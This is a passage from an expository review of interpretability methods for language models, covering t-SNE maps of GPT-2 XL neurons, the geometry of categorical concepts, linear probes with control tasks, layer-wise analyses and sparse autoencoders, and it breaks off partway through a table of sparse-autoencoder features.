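For the t-SNE study, the group selected 1,671 pairs of neurons in which 15% to 85% of the precursor's core-tokens are taken-tokens, and analysed 1,610 of them. The selected pairs are under 3% of the 64,000 pairs, and their lists overlap unusually heavily. This time the group left out the membership columns, so the labels did not influence the maps.

On each map, the group marked the centroids (average positions) of the taken-tokens and the left-tokens, then checked whether both lay in the same quadrant, one of the four areas formed by the map's two axes. The centroids lay in different quadrants in 87% of cases, and a chi-square test rejected the hypothesis that their positions were independent. Pichat and colleagues conclude that the target neuron forms its sub-dimension in a distinct zone of the embedding space.

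Two points that land on a map independently lie in different quadrants 75% of the time. The two centroids aren't independent, however, because t-SNE maps are usually centred on the origin, at least roughly. If a map with 22 taken-tokens and 78 left-tokens is centred exactly, then

22 · c_taken + 78 · c_left = 0, so c_left ≈ −.28 · c_taken

The centroids then lie on opposite sides of the origin, and so in different quadrants, whatever the labels are. The group's maps can't all have been centred exactly, since 13% of the pairs shared a quadrant. The chance rate for such maps is therefore probably between 75% and 100%, and the observed 87% is in the middle of that range. The centroids differed on both axes in 39% of cases, the most over-represented arrangement, as one would expect of roughly centred maps.

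Quadrants are also a poor measure of distance. Rotating a t-SNE map leaves its fit unchanged but can move two centroids into the same quadrant or out of it. The paper argues that without categorical segmentation, the centroids would be in the same place, but any two groups of tokens have different centroids. For random groups of 22 and 78, the expected distance in the full space is about

√(1/22 + 1/78) ≈ .24

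times a token's typical distance from the common centre.

Some of the maps contain recognisable groups. The taken-tokens of precursor 6010 and target 93 include "wiki", "encyclopedia", "emails", "subscribe" and "tweet", which the researchers assign to digital communication. But readers can see this grouping from the list of tokens, without the map.

### Measuring separation without a map

Before relying on a t-SNE map, a researcher should redraw it with, say, ten random seeds and perplexities of 5, 15 and 30. Groups that separate on only some of the maps may be artifacts of t-SNE.

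The researcher should then measure the separation in the full space. For taken-tokens and left-tokens, this means calculating the distance between the two centroids across all 1,600 numbers. The researcher then shuffles the labels a thousand times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart. Another option is a linear probe, but it should be judged only by its accuracy on new tokens. With 1,600 numbers per token, a linear rule can almost always separate 100 tokens perfectly, even if the labels are random.

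Most of the group's taken-tokens would probably pass the shuffling test because of their higher similarity. The matched control with unconnected neurons is stricter and also works for these distances.

### Clusters across a whole layer

Researchers can also cluster the vectors of an entire layer, rather than the tokens on one neuron's list. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi and colleagues did this for words in context at different layers of BERT. Their algorithm starts with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until a chosen number remains. Human annotators then named the clusters, producing a dataset of 174 labels and about a million labelled word occurrences. Some clusters, such as those for kinds of animals or demographic groups, didn't follow any standard linguistic scheme, and several combined meaning with grammar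 or word form. Clusters in the lower layers were mostly shallow lexical groups, while those in the higher layers reflected semantic relations.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad and colleagues automatically matched clusters to a large set of human-defined concepts. This kind of procedure gives a cluster a label if a fixed share of its members, such as 90%, have that label. Across seven language models, clusters based on features such as affixes again dominated the lower layers, and grammatical relations were clearer in the middle and higher layers. If GPT-2 XL follows this pattern, its first two layers should group many tokens by spelling, as they do in several of Pichat's examples.

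Matching clusters to categories can make a layer look more conceptual than it is. For example, a cluster of twenty occurrences of "horse" would count as 100% animal even if the model had only kept the word's identity. Researchers should therefore require several distinct words per cluster and repeat the procedure on the input embeddings. If clusters change with depth, that also doesn't show that a layer built its clusters from the previous layer's, or that any later block uses them.

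### A category as a polytope

The methods so far look for groups in vectors without specifying the shape a category should have. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a shape from how a model computes its output. In its last step, the model compares its final vector for the text, λ, with an output vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · g(y)).

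Suppose that adding a vector ℓ to λ makes the model more likely to continue with an animal. This changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

ℓ · g(dog) − ℓ · g(cat)

If ℓ stands for "animal" and nothing else, it shouldn't favor either word, so the difference must be zero. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with ℓ, and the same reasoning applies to all other words, for which one can set the value to 0. Written with a vector u of length 1, the condition is

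u · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not

Park and colleagues represent "animal" by the vector b · u, so the vector's length is as informative as its direction. A word's inner product with this vector shows whether the word belongs to the category.

A concept with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, has one vector for each value. The concept is represented by a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains these vectors. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors are the corners of a simplex if the model can produce every possible mixture of probabilities over the values. In a simplex, no corner lies in the flat space spanned by the others, so three values form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

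Their result for hierarchies concerns the offset from a general concept to a more specific one. Changing the expected word from an animal to a mammal should affect which animal comes next, but not the probability that it is an animal. Under this requirement, the offset is orthogonal to the parent's vector:

(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) · ℓ_animal = 0

In an invented three-dimensional example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "dog" (2, 1, 1.5). The offset from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". But the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of .89, because each category's vector is the vector of the category above it plus an offset.

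The result depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings, which means subtracting the vocabulary's mean vector μ and rescaling by its covariance matrix Σ:

g = Σ^(−1/2) (γ − μ)

Here γ is the original unembedding. Afterwards, the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. This also removes the shared direction that raises ordinary cosines.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma 2B, using the words that belong to each concept. The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges words by what they are a kind of. They compared the cosines between these vectors with the distances between concepts in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control. They also found that each offset was nearly at a right angle to its parent. The version published in 2025 added Meta's LLaMA-3. The method covers only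 the output step and concepts whose members are single tokens, whereas *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also covers intermediate layers and longer names.

### Random vectors with the same shape

Critics replied that much of this geometry appears even without concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with meaningless categories made of random words, and these also formed simplices. Four random points in a space of 2,048 dimensions (the size of Gemma 2B's vectors) practically never lie in one plane, so they almost always form a tetrahedron, and a drawing of one is not evidence for a category.

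A similar objection applies to orthogonality. The cosine of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, and whitening brings real token vectors closer to orthogonal as well. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that even random, untrained unembeddings show the same geometry after whitening.

High dimension alone doesn't make the offset orthogonal to its parent, though. A simplified calculation shows what else is involved. Let each concept's vector be the average of its members' vectors, and suppose that the members are random vectors of squared length d that are nearly orthogonal to one another. The parent has n members and the child m. If all the child's members are also members of the parent, then

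c · p ≈ d/n and p · p ≈ d/n, so (c − p) · p ≈ 0

The offset is orthogonal to the parent although neither category means anything, simply because the parent's average includes the child's members. Now suppose that the two sets have no members in common. The inner product c · p is then close to zero, and the cosine between offset and parent is about

−√(m / (m + n))

With 10 members in the child and 100 in the parent, this is −.30. So the natural control of comparing true parents with randomly chosen ones would show a clear difference even if the categories were meaningless.

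In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park confirmed that set inclusion still produced orthogonality after the unembeddings were shuffled among the words. He then split the data so that the vectors for a concept and its parent came from different words. The shuffled vectors no longer gave orthogonal offsets, as the calculation predicts, but the real ones did. This is much better evidence than the original angles, because the vector for "animal" can match the animal component of "mammal" without shared words only if different animal words have something in common.

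The length of a concept's vector is informative too. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* tried the method on random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also found simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than those for animals. Averaging explains this, because the less similar a set of vectors is, the shorter their average. The average of 100 orthogonal unit vectors has a length of only .10, but if their average cosine is .2, the length is .46. Researchers should therefore report how far a category's corners lie from the centre and compare this with random sets of the same size.

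Even if the geometry is real, it is limited evidence about what the model uses. The model must use the inner products at the output, because they determine the probabilities. If λ contains the vector for "animal", animal words become more likely. But the unembeddings don't show that any earlier block writes this vector into the residual stream, or that a middle block reads it.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

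The splitting test suggests that animal words share a component but doesn't explain where it comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to which words occur near one another in text. For words i and j, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that both words occur within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. M is positive if the words occur together more often than chance predicts. For a pair that does so twice as often, it is .67. Measured in a corpus, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet, so "tree" occurs more often with "plant" than with "organism".

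This matters because word2vec's vectors can be calculated approximately from M. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word one fixed vector and has no stack of layers. To calculate the vectors, one finds M's eigenvectors, which are its independent patterns of variation, and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue, which measures the pattern's strength. Nava and Wyart assume that M's entries depend only on the distance between words in the hierarchy and fall as that distance grows. For a symmetrical tree, they prove that the strongest pattern mainly reflects how general a word is, and that the remaining patterns, in order of strength, separate large branches before small ones.

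Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The fitted curve is

f(distance) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · distance)

"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, so the pattern that separates them has an eigenvalue of f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The strongest pattern that separates the three plant words from the three animal words has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.71, because the words within each branch reinforce one another. Word2vec would therefore separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish, even though its input never includes the information that birds are animals.

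To see whether real vectors follow this order, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each top word. They compared the k strongest patterns in the vectors with the k patterns the theory predicts. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/15 by chance. The measured overlap was well above that for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. They kept only words that are single tokens in Gemma and have one meaning within the set, so the result doesn't cover ambiguous words such as "duck".

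They also calculated vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park's orthogonality test to them. The offsets were nearly orthogonal to their parents, as in Gemma, while the offsets from randomly assigned parents were not. This control is weaker than the splitting test because 70% of the member words were drawn independently for each concept, so parent and child still shared many words. In the simplified calculation with 100 and 10 random members, such samples give a cosine of about −.10 for true parents and −.30 for unrelated ones, so shared words may account for part of the pattern. The comparison of the strongest patterns avoids this problem because it uses the vectors of individual words.

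Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the slightly weaker claim that the shape can arise without a mechanism for hierarchies. The results don't rule out that a model uses the shape once it exists. The theory applies directly only to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart name the training of transformers, the type of model that includes GPT-2 and Gemma, as an open problem.

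The co-occurrence account makes the shared embedding a stronger rival explanation for Pichat's overlaps in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same table for input embeddings and unembeddings, so if the Gemma result carries over, the hierarchy is already in the vectors that enter layer 0. A researcher can check this by running the comparison on GPT-2 XL's embedding table before looking for categories in any layer.

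### Geometry that moves with context

These tests on embeddings and unembeddings give each token a single position, but context changes a token's vector inside the model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured these changes in 23 models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that directed the model to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its vector in one of the other five prompts minus its vector in the neutral one.

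The words moved in different directions, and the strongest single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in displacements. In the four models with reported word-level results, concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (correlations of −.21 to −.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved shorter distances (−.22 to −.32). These relations are consistent but weak, since a correlation of −.3 accounts for 9% of the variance.

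The authors then tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. For each test word, they measured how similar its displacement in the first model was to those of other words, then used these similarities as weights to average the other words' displacements in the second model. The prediction was significantly better than chance, and distorting the relations between the words made it worse. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had displacements more similar to those of the largest Qwen2.5 model (a correlation of .78). The number of parameters was a weaker predictor of this similarity (.31).

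This agreement makes it unlikely that the geometry comes from one model's random starting weights. Hu and colleagues also report that co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the shared positions of concepts and that scrambling the context destroys the agreement. But models trained on similar text could learn the same arrangement even if they don't use it.

Steering experiments come closer to testing whether a model uses such structure, because they change a vector inside the model and observe the output. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) constructed 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in two Llama models. Each axis is the average difference between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites. The positions of 360 words on these axes correlated with human ratings, at more than .8 for the best axes and more than .3 for the weakest.

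The axes are not independent. If they were orthogonal, any three components would account for about 9% (3/32) of their total variance. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Axes made from random pairs of words would be a better baseline, since a model's vectors may lie mostly along a few directions whatever words one chooses.

The researchers then added one axis to the model's vectors for a word, scaled to a third of the existing vector's length, and asked the model to rate the word on another axis. When they moved "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, the model was also more likely to call it soft. Across all pairs of axes, these side effects were larger when the two axes pointed in more similar directions. Both the intended effects and the side effects were smaller in the larger model.

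This is evidence that later blocks respond to these directions, and maps and clusters can't provide such evidence. But it doesn't show that the angle between two axes has a purpose. A vector that points partly along the soft–hard axis already has a "soft" component, so adding it should shift the soft–hard rating as long as the model uses the axis at all. The experiment also covers only one type of question, so it doesn't test reuse.

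## Probing each layer for category membership

Researchers choose a category before they train a linear probe, whereas they name clusters of a layer's vectors after finding them. Training a probe for "animal" at every layer shows how easily an observer can read that category at each depth.

### From a word list to a layer profile

For GPT-2 XL, a researcher might choose 300 animal words and 300 other nouns that are about as common. The other nouns should include plants, foods and tools, because a probe trained only to separate words like "horse" from words like "justice" may pick up the difference between concrete and abstract words. Each word then follows the same ten openings, such as "Yesterday we talked about the", so the context can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

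The researcher runs these texts through the model and saves the residual stream at the word's last token, once at the embedding and once after each of the 48 layers. For each of these 49 depths, a separate linear probe estimates the probability that the word is an animal:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the saved vector, w a list of 1,600 weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the loss

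L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is 1 for animals and 0 for other nouns. The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Vectors in later layers are usually longer, so a probe can use smaller weights there and the same penalty constrains it less. Standardising the 1,600 numbers at each depth removes this difference.

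The researcher trains the probes on 400 of the words and plots their accuracy on the other 200. All forms of a word ("horse", "horses", "Horse") belong on the same side of this split. A stricter version holds out whole branches, for instance training on mammals and birds and testing on fish and insects.

### High accuracy without new structure

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what a layer computes. One reason is overfitting, so accuracy counts only when it is measured on new data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples. It also repeats the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

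Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't show that a layer represents the category "animal" if those sentences contain the same words as the training sentences. The probe may have memorised that "horse" goes with the label "animal", in which case it only needs to recognise the word "horse", which is easy in the early layers.

Even when a probe succeeds on new words, the category information may come from the embeddings. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. A probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%, and a classifier that used only word frequencies in the text reached 54.6%, so layer 11 added about nine points. Comparing layer 11 only with the shuffled-label accuracy of 10.6% would overstate its contribution as 53 points.

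### Random labels and the length of a code

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard control for word memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

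| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained recurrent layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains 0.1 points of accuracy, but it can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The comparison of layers is more troubling, because layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there.

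Selectivity can also mislead, because it rises when a word's identity becomes harder to read, even if the real category is no easier to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control labels wrongly ignore context, since "love" would always be labelled a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

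Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The first block has t₁ labels, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels, where p is the probability that the probe trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. Suppose 400 words are each labeled as an animal or not, which would take 400 bits to send without a probe. The first 100 labels take one bit each. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of .8 for the next 100 words and .9 for the last 200, those two groups need about 32 and 30 bits, for a total of about 163. When a category is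 easier to learn from a layer, the probabilities rise sooner and the code is shorter.

At ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which made the random tags look more strongly encoded. Code length put the two tasks in the right order, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, the order was wrong in eight when judged by accuracy and in none when judged by code length.

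They also kept ELMo's trained embeddings and gave all higher layers random weights. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% at the embedding, 95.7% in the first random layer and 97.8% in the first trained layer. About two thirds of the rise needed no training above the embeddings, because even random weights mix in information from neighbouring words. A rise above the embedding baseline in GPT-2 needs the same check.

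### Controls in recent studies

A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the answer to suspiciously high accuracy. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) follows Hewitt and Liang closely, assigning each word a random tag, and adds the raw embeddings as a baseline. Other studies now put more work into measuring how much a classifier could achieve from superficial properties of the text alone.

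*Learning to Read Out* (2026) has the most relevant controls for "animal" because it probes for WordNet categories in Pythia-160M, a small language model. One control uses only a token's frequency, length, vector length, spacing and character type. Another replaces the category with random tokens that match its members on these properties, and a third shuffles the labels among matching tokens. The last two use 20 repetitions each, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about .048.

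*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier given only strings of three to five characters. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires building the strongest possible classifier from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats its analysis with a hidden layer to check whether a linear probe misses something. The hidden layer raised accuracy only from .961 to .969 in one comparison and lowered it in others.

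These controls can change how we interpret a whole profile. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as tense or number. Probes for the dictionary form were accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero in every language. Probes could read inflection at all depths, with a selectivity of .4 to .6. Many words share an inflection, just as many share the property "animal", so a probe can learn a rule for it instead of memorizing each word.

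### An invented profile for "animal"

All figures in this example are invented. A researcher trains probes on 400 words at three depths of GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of the table show the probes' results on the training words in new sentences, first with the true labels and then with a random label for each word. The last column shows their results on 200 new words.

| Depth | Known words, true labels | Known words, random labels | New words, true labels |
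|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| After layer 1 | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| After layer 24 | 99% | 80% | 94% |

The probe scores 100% at the embedding, but it fits random labels equally well, so the score isn't evidence that the embedding encodes categories. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy with the true labels and with random ones, rises from 0 at the embedding to 19 points after layer 24. Accuracy with the true labels doesn't rise. The gap grows because the random labels become harder to fit, probably because the word's identity is harder to read.

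A probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on new words at every depth. This control can reveal a mistake, such as a word that appears on both sides of the split, but it can't show whether one layer is better than another. For that, each layer's score should be compared with the 86% at the embedding. The layer 1 probe gets only two more of the 200 words right, which is well within the range of chance. The layer 24 probe gets 16 more right. It could do this by correcting 20 of the embedding probe's errors and making four new ones. If the two depths were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be about .0015.

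By layer 24, the layers have rearranged the vectors so that one linear rule covers more animals, including ones not in the training set. Strictly speaking, this adds no information about "horse", since the token alone determines that a horse is an animal. If a copy of the model with the trained embeddings and random weights in all 48 layers does no better than 86%, the layers learned this arrangement. The profile doesn't show whether they built it from earlier categories.

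Ambiguous words help test whether a probe detects a word's meaning in context or only its identity. The researcher applies the probes trained on unambiguous words to "bat" in "In the cave hung a bat" and "The player swung a bat". Both sentences end in the same token with the same embedding, so a probe at the embedding must assign both to the same category and get one wrong. On a balanced set of such pairs, with words like "seal", "crane" and "mole", it scores exactly 50%. A higher score in a later layer can come only from the context.

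The probe's answer for "bat" might come from the context alone. Attention may have copied "cave" into the vector for "bat", and caves may occur with animals in the texts. To check this, the researcher should put "lamp" in both sentences. If the probe also classifies the lamp in the cave as an animal, it is detecting the sentence's topic. If its answer changes for "bat" but not for "lamp", the layer has combined the word with its context, which is much closer to what we would expect of a concept.

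### The first two layers and the rest of GPT-2

Experiments on whole layers suggest that depth matters for more than a single category. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer severely damaged their predictions. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

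Lad and colleagues propose four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names (detokenisation). The next layers build features from the context but make little progress towards predicting the next token. From about the middle, the model turns these features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen those predictions. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that processing may differ between kinds of token. They measured in their own models that attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens, but their claim that probes improve most in the second stage rests on earlier studies of other properties, such as place and time.

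*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) illustrates detokenisation with the name "Beats Music", which models assemble from separate tokens in their early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured how many layers this assembly takes in twelve models. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, and five to ten in models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

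If GPT-2 XL follows this pattern, Pichat's group studied layers where the model is still combining tokens into words. One of the core-tokens in their examples is "Nicarag", a fragment whose remaining letters come in the next token. Layers 0 and 1 are also only 4% of the model's depth, and Lad and colleagues consider layer 0 exceptional, so results from the transition between these two layers are a poor basis for claims about the other 46.

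The swaps help test whether each layer builds on the one before. Swapping two neighbouring layers makes the second run before the first, so it lacks the output that supposedly supplies its categories. In the middle of the models, this did less damage than deleting a layer. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order. The experiment measured predictions rather than categories, so a few categories could still depend on a strict order. But swaps would probably do much more harm if every middle layer needed the categories from the layer immediately before it.

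Later layers don't always give better representations. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. An intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. The tests covered Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and other models, but not GPT-2, and the tasks concerned whole texts. The best layer also depends on the property being probed. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) summarises work in which shallow layers were enough for simple tasks but complex abstractions needed deeper ones. A layer-by-layer profile for "animal" therefore can't replace one for "unverified assertions", the label Pichat's group gave neuron 121.

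### Hierarchies that are readable but not always used

An ordinary probe needs training examples of every category, so it can't recognise members of "Japan" if "Japan" was missing from its training data. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* gets around this with a method called linear hierarchical encoding. From eight examples, the method estimates a linear map that takes the vector s of a member to the vector o of the category above it:

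o ≈ Ws + b

Running the map backwards gives a direction for any category whose own vector is known:

v = W†(o − b)

W† is an approximate inverse of W. The method averages this direction over examples and scales it to length 1. It then assigns a new member to the category whose v has the largest inner product with s.

The dataset covers locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with chains such as the one from Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. The location set has 27,971 places at the lowest level. The researchers kept only relations that a model could already identify in a multiple-choice test. They split the data by branch, so for locations they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

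In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was .68 for locations, .72 for organisms, .89 for people, .93 for organisations and .52 for research topics. A conventional linear classifier scored lower in every domain, although its training data included part of the test set. The main comparison has no baseline from the embeddings, and some names contain the answer, as "The New York Times Company" contains "company". In the two Llama and two Qwen3 models, the best settings used the member's vector from between 38% and 63% of the way through the layers. The researchers chose these settings partly for how well they could change the model's output, so these depths don't reflect only how readable category membership is.

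The map can identify a category accurately even when its directions rarely change the model's prediction as intended. When the researchers trained the map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs of domains. But when they added the resulting directions to the model's activations, the intended change in prediction became much rarer, and it almost never happened for some pairs. The gap can be large even within a domain. On examples shared by all four models, accuracy for organisms in Qwen3 14B was .80, but only 12% of the interventions succeeded.

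The study also compared the overall shape of the hierarchies. The average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a set of ordinary nouns. However, the nouns' vectors came straight from the model, while the hierarchies' vectors had been passed through the inverse map and averaged. Some of the difference may come from this processing.

Voita and Titov's random layers are an even clearer case of a probe finding information that the model doesn't use. A probe read parts of speech from the first random layer with 95.7% accuracy, although no layer above it had been trained to use that information. A failed probe is equally limited as evidence that information is absent. *Excess Separability* points out that it shows only that the property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked. GPT-2 might still compute "animal" in a form that a linear probe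 misses, or at a token other than the animal word itself.

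## Extracting sparse features as candidate categories

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder produces candidate categories without being given them in advance. It often produces thousands, which the researcher then has to check. The method is based on the assumption that a model can store more features than it has neurons or dimensions.

### Superposition

GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 numbers per token, but text contains far more than 768 things worth distinguishing. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector as

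x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature's direction, each a is its strength, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Overlapping features therefore seldom occur together, which limits the confusion between them.

Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It could use directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for "animal", (−.5, .87) for "law" and (−.5, −.87) for "football". Law and football lower the first number by the same amount, so you can't distinguish them by that number alone. On this view, several features overlap on a polysemantic neuron in the same way, and only the pattern across many neurons separates them.

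Pichat and colleagues look for the explanation inside the neuron, dividing its category into sub-dimensions taken from its precursors. Their account and superposition can both explain why a neuron's top tokens seem more alike than its weaker ones. In their account, the top tokens fit several sub-dimensions at once. Under superposition, weak activations may come from features that overlap only slightly with the neuron. The order of the tokens therefore can't be used to tell which account is right.

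One of the group's own analyses suggests that the sub-dimensions are hardly separate. The group averaged across 463 layer-1 neurons with exactly four usable taken-clusters and applied PCA to the tokens' four scores. The first component accounted for 93.5% of the variance, so a single number could nearly replace all four scores. Averaging may have removed differences between neurons, although the group reports the same main trends in individual neurons.

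An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts, though they may both be partly right. Neuron 1 in layer 1 shares football words with one precursor and Spanish names with another. If Pichat's group is right, setting the football precursor to zero should weaken the neuron's response to "goalkeeper" but not to "Juan". If football is a direction spread over many layer-0 neurons, setting one of them to zero should change the response to "goalkeeper" little, while removing the whole direction should weaken it.

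### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features and their strengths from the activations alone. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a long list f of feature activations. In the simplest version, σ is the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

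L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the encoder and decoder use the three correct directions and no constants. A token with an animal strength of 2 has the vector (2, 0). The encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the last two to zero. The decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is zero, and with λ = .1 the loss is .2.

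A token that is both animal and legal, each with a strength of 2, has the vector (1, 1.73). The products are now 1, 1 and −2. The autoencoder identifies the right two features but gives each only half its strength, and the loss rises to 1.2. If such combinations are rare in the training text, the three directions are still a good solution.

Other designs control sparsity by keeping only the k largest activations for each token (TopK autoencoders) or by learning a separate threshold for each feature (JumpReLU autoencoders).

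Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU autoencoders on the residual stream just before layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens of web text. Five of them are:

| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

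The last column measures how well GPT-2 still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the stream. Replacing the stream with zeros would give 0%, and leaving it unchanged would give 100%. Larger dictionaries score higher, but the gains become small.

### One concept in dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can split a category into more specific features, which is called feature splitting. Days of the week are the clearest example. In the dictionary with 768 features, a single feature fires strongly on all seven days. In the one with 98,304, ten features fire on them, three on every day and seven on one day each. Calendar years split less neatly. Even in the largest dictionaries, most year features cover a range of years or a pattern such as the ends of decades.

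More abstract concepts are harder to follow. Neuronpedia has pages for single features in three of these dictionaries, and their labels might suggest that a concept of classification becomes narrower:

| Dictionary | Label | Tokens promoted most (selection) | Share of tokens that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | classification and categorization | ifications, ifiers, ically, mates | .528% |
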